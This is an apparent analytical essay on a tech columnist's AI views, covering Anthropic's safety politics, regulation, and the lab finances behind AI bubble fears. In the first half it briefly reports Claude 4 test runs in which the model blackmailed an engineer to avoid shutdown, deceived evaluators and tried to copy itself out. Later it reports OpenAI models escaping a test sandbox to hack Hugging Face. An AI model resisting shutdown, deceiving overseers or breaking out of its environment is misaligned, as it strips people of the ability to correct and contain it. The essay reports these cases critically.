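Amodei thought it made sense that AI could endanger humanity, but he called the doomers' arguments that nobody can build it safely "gobbledygook". Kantrowitz pointed out that he was still assuming people could control the technology. Amodei answered that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that they couldn't, and that Anthropic had got better at controlling its models with each release. His reply addresses the claim that control is impossible, but not the worry he had raised a moment earlier, that the ability to handle the risks might not keep pace with the technology.

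Huang had made a different accusation against Amodei, saying "He believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it." Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He pointed to what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and encourages competitors to copy it. One example is its responsible scaling policy, which ties the training and release of models to how dangerous they are. A company that wanted to be the only builder of AI would be unlikely to help its rivals build it safely, so the evidence favors Amodei.

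The milder charge is harder to dismiss. An Nvidia spokesperson told Kantrowitz that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Kantrowitz had made a similar argument in 2023, but Nvidia had just won a rollback of some of the export controls Amodei favored. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic told Fortune Amodei had asked for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. Amodei complained to Kantrowitz that perhaps $20 trillion of capital was on the side of going as fast as possible, against a company then worth about $60 billion.

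Others think Amodei asks for too little. He wants transparency rules first, so that lawmakers have evidence when they write stricter ones, but he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that these positions conflict. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and at that pace binding rules would arrive after the systems they are supposed to govern.

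The profile is fair to both sides. Kantrowitz reported that some people at OpenAI had seen Amodei's focus on safety as a way to take control of the company. He also reported that Amodei's group left in December 2020 because Amodei, who led the company's model development, didn't decide when OpenAI released a model or how it presented itself to the public. His colleague Jack Clark said they spent half their time trying to convince other people. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems, followed them to Anthropic in 2024. Bankman-Fried appears again as an early investor who directed a reported $500 million of FTX's money to Anthropic. Amodei had noticed enough red flags to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

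In the same piece, Kantrowitz wrote that Kaplan's talk of an intelligence explosion "clearly helps Anthropic market its services", but that models were now coding well enough that "it no longer feels completely insane". He also reported in Big Technology on Anthropic's tests of Claude 4, in which the model repeatedly tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In other simulations, Anthropic's AI tried to deceive evaluators who might rewrite its values, and to copy itself out of the company's systems. Those results came from artificial setups, some designed to provoke bad behavior, so they don't show how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

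### From marketing to a break-in

Kantrowitz and Roy returned to the marketing argument in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Their topics on 10 April included "Is Mythos marketing or a legit breakthrough?" A week later they listed "Mythos seems real btw", and in May they listed the model as proving valuable for cybersecurity. At Kantrowitz's summit in June, Krieger insisted that Anthropic's safety warnings were material and not marketing.

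Kantrowitz has also given a lot of time to people who are more worried than he was in 2023, though hosting them doesn't mean he agrees with them. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. In the Big Technology Podcast episode *Is The AI Going To Escape?*, he argued that "just unplug it" is naive because an AI agent that works faster than people is hard to supervise. Steven Adler came on in February 2026, and in June Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence may arrive sooner than many expect.

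Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's security chief, later joined a Big Technology episode about a report that OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had reportedly escaped a testing environment and reached the internet while trying to get a good score on a cybersecurity test. The episode covered whether this was true misalignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers didn't intend, or the result of a broad instruction with too few safeguards. It also covered the danger of anyone being able to download models with hacking skills. Kantrowitz had expressed concern for open-source developers in his column but had not addressed this risk of open development.

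This doesn't contradict what Kantrowitz told Big Think about nuclear codes, because Hugging Face is not a military target. But his reassurance rested partly on the idea that people decide what AI can access, and the OpenAI models reportedly escaped the environment their testers had put them in. The incident also fits the milder part of Soares's argument, that training a model to complete tasks doesn't guarantee it will stay within the limits people intended, although it is not evidence that a model wants to harm anyone.

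In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. Osterhout (2026) reports in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that some people called the post a marketing ploy. Kantrowitz's 2023 suspicion doesn't easily apply here, since Coxon was accusing his former employers of "gambling with our lives". The political scientist Ian Bremmer objected instead that Coxon had spent only six weeks in the job. According to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon said that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'", a comparison the Big Think article had dismissed.

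### Who the rules hit

The labs have begun to propose rules of their own. Hassabis suggested an industry body modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and Amodei supported the idea on 15 August 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). Most of the proposed body's board would be independent, and it could revoke a company's certification. The safety researcher Adam Gleave complained on the same program that under voluntary commitments the labs assess their own models and never rate one as high risk.

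Kantrowitz warned in 2023 about this situation, in which the leading companies help design the system that governs them. An independent majority would make capture harder. Much would also depend on what certification cost and whether small developers needed it. Political pressure for regulation has grown since his warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that six AI companies signed a White House accord in October and that the November midterms favored candidates who backed AI regulation.

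By the time of Kantrowitz's summit in June, the government had put export controls on Anthropic's latest model and forced the company to withdraw both Fable and Mythos. Stamos said at the summit that Mythos was the best public model at finding bugs but not an unprecedented one. He thought the real breakthrough had come a year earlier, with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and had gone largely unnoticed. He compared it to a high school track meet where "all the kids are running Olympic times".

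Kantrowitz wrote afterward that the White House seemed to be reviewing and approving each new model. Aaron Levie of Box told the summit that this effectively fulfilled the dream of the people who had signed the pause letter, and that it would have taken a shock to bring about such a system. The comparison is loose, because the letter asked labs to stop *training* more powerful models for six months, while a review before release leaves them free to train whatever they like. In his 2023 column, Kantrowitz had expected heavy government involvement to help the big AI companies, so it was awkward that Anthropic, which had signed the extinction statement, had to take its best models off the market.

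## Will the spending pay off? Lab competition and fears of a bubble

The labs can keep building only while investors expect to get their money back. In January 2026, Kantrowitz told Hassabis he had a three-step theory of how the AI business could "all fall apart". Training runs would bring limited returns, and small models such as Google's Gemini Flash would make AI as cheap to run as search. The huge infrastructure commitments would then become useless, and the collapse would spread from company to company.

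Falling token prices would reduce AI companies' revenue only if usage grew too slowly to make up for them. If the price halves and customers use three times as many tokens, revenue rises by half. A fall in revenue would be dangerous because companies borrow and sign contracts for data centers years ahead, and those payments stay the same even if token prices collapse.

Hassabis called the scenario plausible but not likely. He thought AI had already proved itself, particularly in science, and that a vast number of products remained to be made because even the people building today's models didn't know everything the models could do. He found it unsustainable that some startups were raising tens of billions of dollars in their first funding rounds with "no product or research", while Google could use AI to improve products that already made money. He said his job was to make sure Google won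 whether or not a bubble burst.

This is a good answer about Google, but Kantrowitz had asked about the infrastructure. A technology can last even if the people who paid for its early infrastructure lose their money, as many investors in British railways did in the 1840s.

### The case for building more

A month earlier, Kantrowitz had asked Altman how OpenAI could meet $1.4 trillion in commitments with revenue of around $20 billion. Altman said that exponential growth put the company on track, and that "checkpoints along the way" gave it some flexibility if it got its timing or math a little wrong. Hiner highlighted another of Altman's remarks from the interview, that OpenAI would spend the money "over a long period of time" and that he wished it could go faster.

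Altman blamed the losses on the growing cost of training, according to the investor site Longport. He expected inference, or running finished models for customers, to take up a larger share of OpenAI's computing power as revenue grew, and eventually to pay for the training. He also said that OpenAI had always been short of computing power, which limited its revenue.

Brockman said twice in 2026 that computing power was falling short of demand. In the spring he told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough for even its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. At the June summit he said the world would never have enough to satisfy demand, since only 10 or 20 million people were using agents so far. Companies had begun to question how many tokens their employees were using. Kantrowitz still came away thinking that the consensus was for spending to keep rising,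 though most of the speakers sold AI or products built on it.

A shortage at OpenAI's current prices doesn't prove that customers would pay enough to cover the cost. In an extreme example from 2025, the developer Kieran Klaassen told Kantrowitz that he had got $6,000 worth of Claude usage in one month from a $200 subscription. The $6,000 is what Anthropic would have charged him by the token, not what it spent, but the company soon put new limits on heavy users.

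Aaron Levie's evidence is more useful because Box has to buy its AI. He told the summit that Box's first AI features used about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per task, and that its latest agents might use 1 million to 5 million. People kept telling him AI was supposed to get cheaper, and he answered that companies were giving it harder work faster than the models were becoming more efficient.

### What a task costs

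Whether Levie is right depends on how fast prices fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on each of five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Across the benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year.

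The rate of decline varies a lot with the test. Roodman and Bye found a 7- to 10-fold yearly drop on game-based puzzles and a 16- to 19-fold drop on math. Earlier research cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a 24.5-fold yearly drop on one math benchmark and a 3.23-fold drop on another.

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token. Levie gave no dates for the increase at Box, but the smallest rise within his ranges is 50-fold, from 20,000 tokens to 1 million. If that rise took one year while prices fell 13-fold, a task would cost almost four times as much (50/13). If it took two years and prices kept falling at the same rate, they would fall 169-fold, and a task would cost about 70% less (50/169). The cost would be unchanged if the rise took about a year and a half.

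This is a simplification, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost per question, which already reflects how many tokens a model uses to answer it. Their figure also applies to a buyer who is satisfied with last year's performance and switches to the cheapest model that provides it. A company that moves to each new, more expensive model gets better work but not the full drop in price. Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the coding company Replit, told Kantrowitz in 2025 that the cost of using Anthropic's models had stopped falling. Amodei thought that customers who pay the same for a better model are getting more intelligence per dollar.

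Data on what companies actually pay suggest a much slower decline. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported figures from Ramp, a spending-management platform. The average price that American businesses on Ramp paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. At that rate, prices would fall about 2.9-fold in a year. The table repeats the calculation with both rates.

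| Yearly fall in price | Cost per task if tokens rise 50-fold in one year | Cost per task if the rise takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (cheapest model with a fixed score) | 3.8 times the original | 0.3 times the original |
| 2.9-fold (average price paid on Ramp) | 17 times the original | 6 times the original |

Ramp's figure probably overstates the price cuts, because it starts from a peak and part of the fall comes from customers choosing simpler models. Levie's account therefore looks right for an ordinary business buyer whose tasks grew as much as Box's.

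### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) had grown from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion by the time Big Technology published its profile of Amodei that July. Kantrowitz reported that the company was still likely to lose about $3 billion that year. Several people in the industry told him that inference had to get cheaper for the business to make sense.

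Most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that built its models into their own products. These customers can switch to a better model, so Anthropic has to keep training new ones. Levie told Kantrowitz that being six months or a year ahead was a clear advantage, especially in coding. But that advantage doesn't last. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls fastest at the start, by about 66% in a quarter, possibly because a lab can charge a premium only until competitors catch up.

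According to the profile, Ravi Mhatre of the venture capital firm Lightspeed was preparing to lead a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in early 2025 when the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer released DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It cost a fortieth as much to use as competing models. The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors suddenly doubted that AI companies would need so many chips.

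Amodei argued that a new model mattered only if it was better than Anthropic's, and that running a free model still took skill and money. Mhatre stayed in the deal because he had estimated that AI capable of knowledge work could have a total market of $15 trillion to $20 trillion, which made a $60 billion valuation look small. Lightspeed wired $1 billion that same day.

On paper, the decision has paid off very well. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 25 times the $61 billion valuation in Kantrowitz's profile, although later share sales will have diluted Lightspeed's stake. DeepSeek also did less damage than investors feared. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp were using open-source or Chinese models by September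 2026, though the threat of cheap alternatives may still have pushed prices down.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127% from a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Annualized, that is about $68 billion, or 15 times the July 2025 figure. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment linked to the company's rising valuation, according to a Register report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The operating loss, which excludes this adjustment, was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier.

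Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter after a better second one, and that its growth slowed. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in those three months, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or close to 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. The Register put its future computing commitments at nearly a trillion dollars. Anthropic has found the customers that Mhatre expected, but its commitments make sense only if the number of customers keeps growing.

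### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The $20 billion that Kantrowitz mentioned to Altman was therefore probably an annualized rate. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that OpenAI was still "far off from profitability". Reports of its operating loss for the quarter range from $10.9 billion, apparently an adjusted figure, to $13.5 billion.

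After the Altman interview, Kantrowitz had warned that the infrastructure plans could be in trouble if OpenAI's growth turned linear. By that standard, the autumn of 2026 was worrying. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion. Sources blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and customers who weren't increasing their spending. Two flat months aren't a trend, especially after a quarter in which revenue grew by about half, but OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

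Altman's argument that inference would eventually pay for training depends on revenue growing faster than computing costs. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose about 2.5-fold in the year after the interview, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing spending has been tripling each year. Anthropic's computing costs have been growing fourfold a year, but its third-quarter revenue grew twelvefold.

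OpenAI's commitments through 2030 totaled $750 billion in December 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). That is a little over half the total Altman had defended a year earlier. The two totals may cover different contracts and years, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI used the flexibility he described. Even the smaller total averages almost $190 billion a year over four years, nearly four times the company's annualized revenue.

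Kantrowitz's most definite prediction in the December column was that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He reached that conclusion after Altman told him he was "0%" excited about running a public company. A year later, OpenAI was still preparing to list its stock.

### Rivals and predictions

Kantrowitz met Altman that December while OpenAI was in a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 model. Kantrowitz said it was the first time he could remember that OpenAI didn't seem to have a clear lead. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, Altman told him that code reds were fairly frequent, that DeepSeek had caused one too, and that Gemini 3 had so far hurt OpenAI less than the company had feared. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had become a bigger worry for OpenAI than Google was, with revenue about 70% higher than OpenAI's.

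Anthropic had got there largely by selling coding tools to businesses. In the spring of 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had been slow to train its models on messy, real-world code but had "caught up", and that people who compared the products tended to prefer OpenAI's. Later figures only partly supported this. By September, OpenAI was winning a growing share of business tokens, but its average price on Ramp was 48 cents per million, compared with 90 cents for Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, thought Anthropic probably still had some power to charge more, though less than before.

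Kantrowitz's December 2025 comment on CNBC about OpenAI's turn toward business customers held up. In November 2026, Brockman announced that those customers provided most of the company's revenue.

Advertising was another point of rivalry. In January 2026 Kantrowitz brought up a joke that nobody could be close to AGI if their business model was ads. Hassabis took it half seriously and asked why a company that believed AGI was close would bother with ads. He also said Google had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, although Kantrowitz had read that Google had told advertisers to expect them that year. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February. By August the ad business was on track to earn $1 billion a year, about 2% of the company's annualized revenue in the autumn and far too little to close the gap.

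### The collapse theory in late 2026

The plateau that Kantrowitz's theory begins with had not arrived. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted in November that the most advanced AI had kept improving since July. Prices, however, had fallen much as he imagined. On Ramp, the most advanced models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Some companies were making cheaper models the default for their staff. Kharazian called this a "crack in the AI thesis", but did not think the bubble had burst.

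The change puts pressure on the labs even when their models improve. OpenAI's average price on Ramp fell 38% between 1 August and early September, so its customers had to use about 60% more tokens to keep its revenue from falling. Anthropic's fell 22%, which requires about 28% more. Kharazian said that businesses would pay high prices but compared each product with the alternatives, and that the mid-priced models had become very good. This suggests a weakness in Kantrowitz's theory, because a slump could start without a plateau. As models improve, last year's can become good enough for most work, so fewer buyers need the best.

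The infrastructure is still useful, but the debt behind it has grown quickly. The Bank of England expected the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It expected financing needs to grow again in 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reported that these companies' total potential exposure, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, was just over $4 trillion. This figure covers what they owe or might have to pay and is not an estimate of losses.

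The Bank's main worry is close to the last part of Kantrowitz's theory. The Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. "Circular" means that the same companies often invest in, supply and buy from each other. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. If Anthropic cut its spending, both could lose revenue while their investments lost value.

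Smaller companies that borrowed to build data centers before they had tenants would probably be the first to fail. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of their bonds could be vulnerable if token prices fall. No chain of failures had happened by late November. Investors' expectations of AI earnings had swung repeatedly and moved markets, but the Bank found that the effects had mostly not spread from one market to another. Alphabet, Google's parent, is one of the six companies in the $4 trillion total, so Hassabis's promise to win either way depends on Alphabet's older businesses earning enough to cover its commitments if demand for AI falls short.
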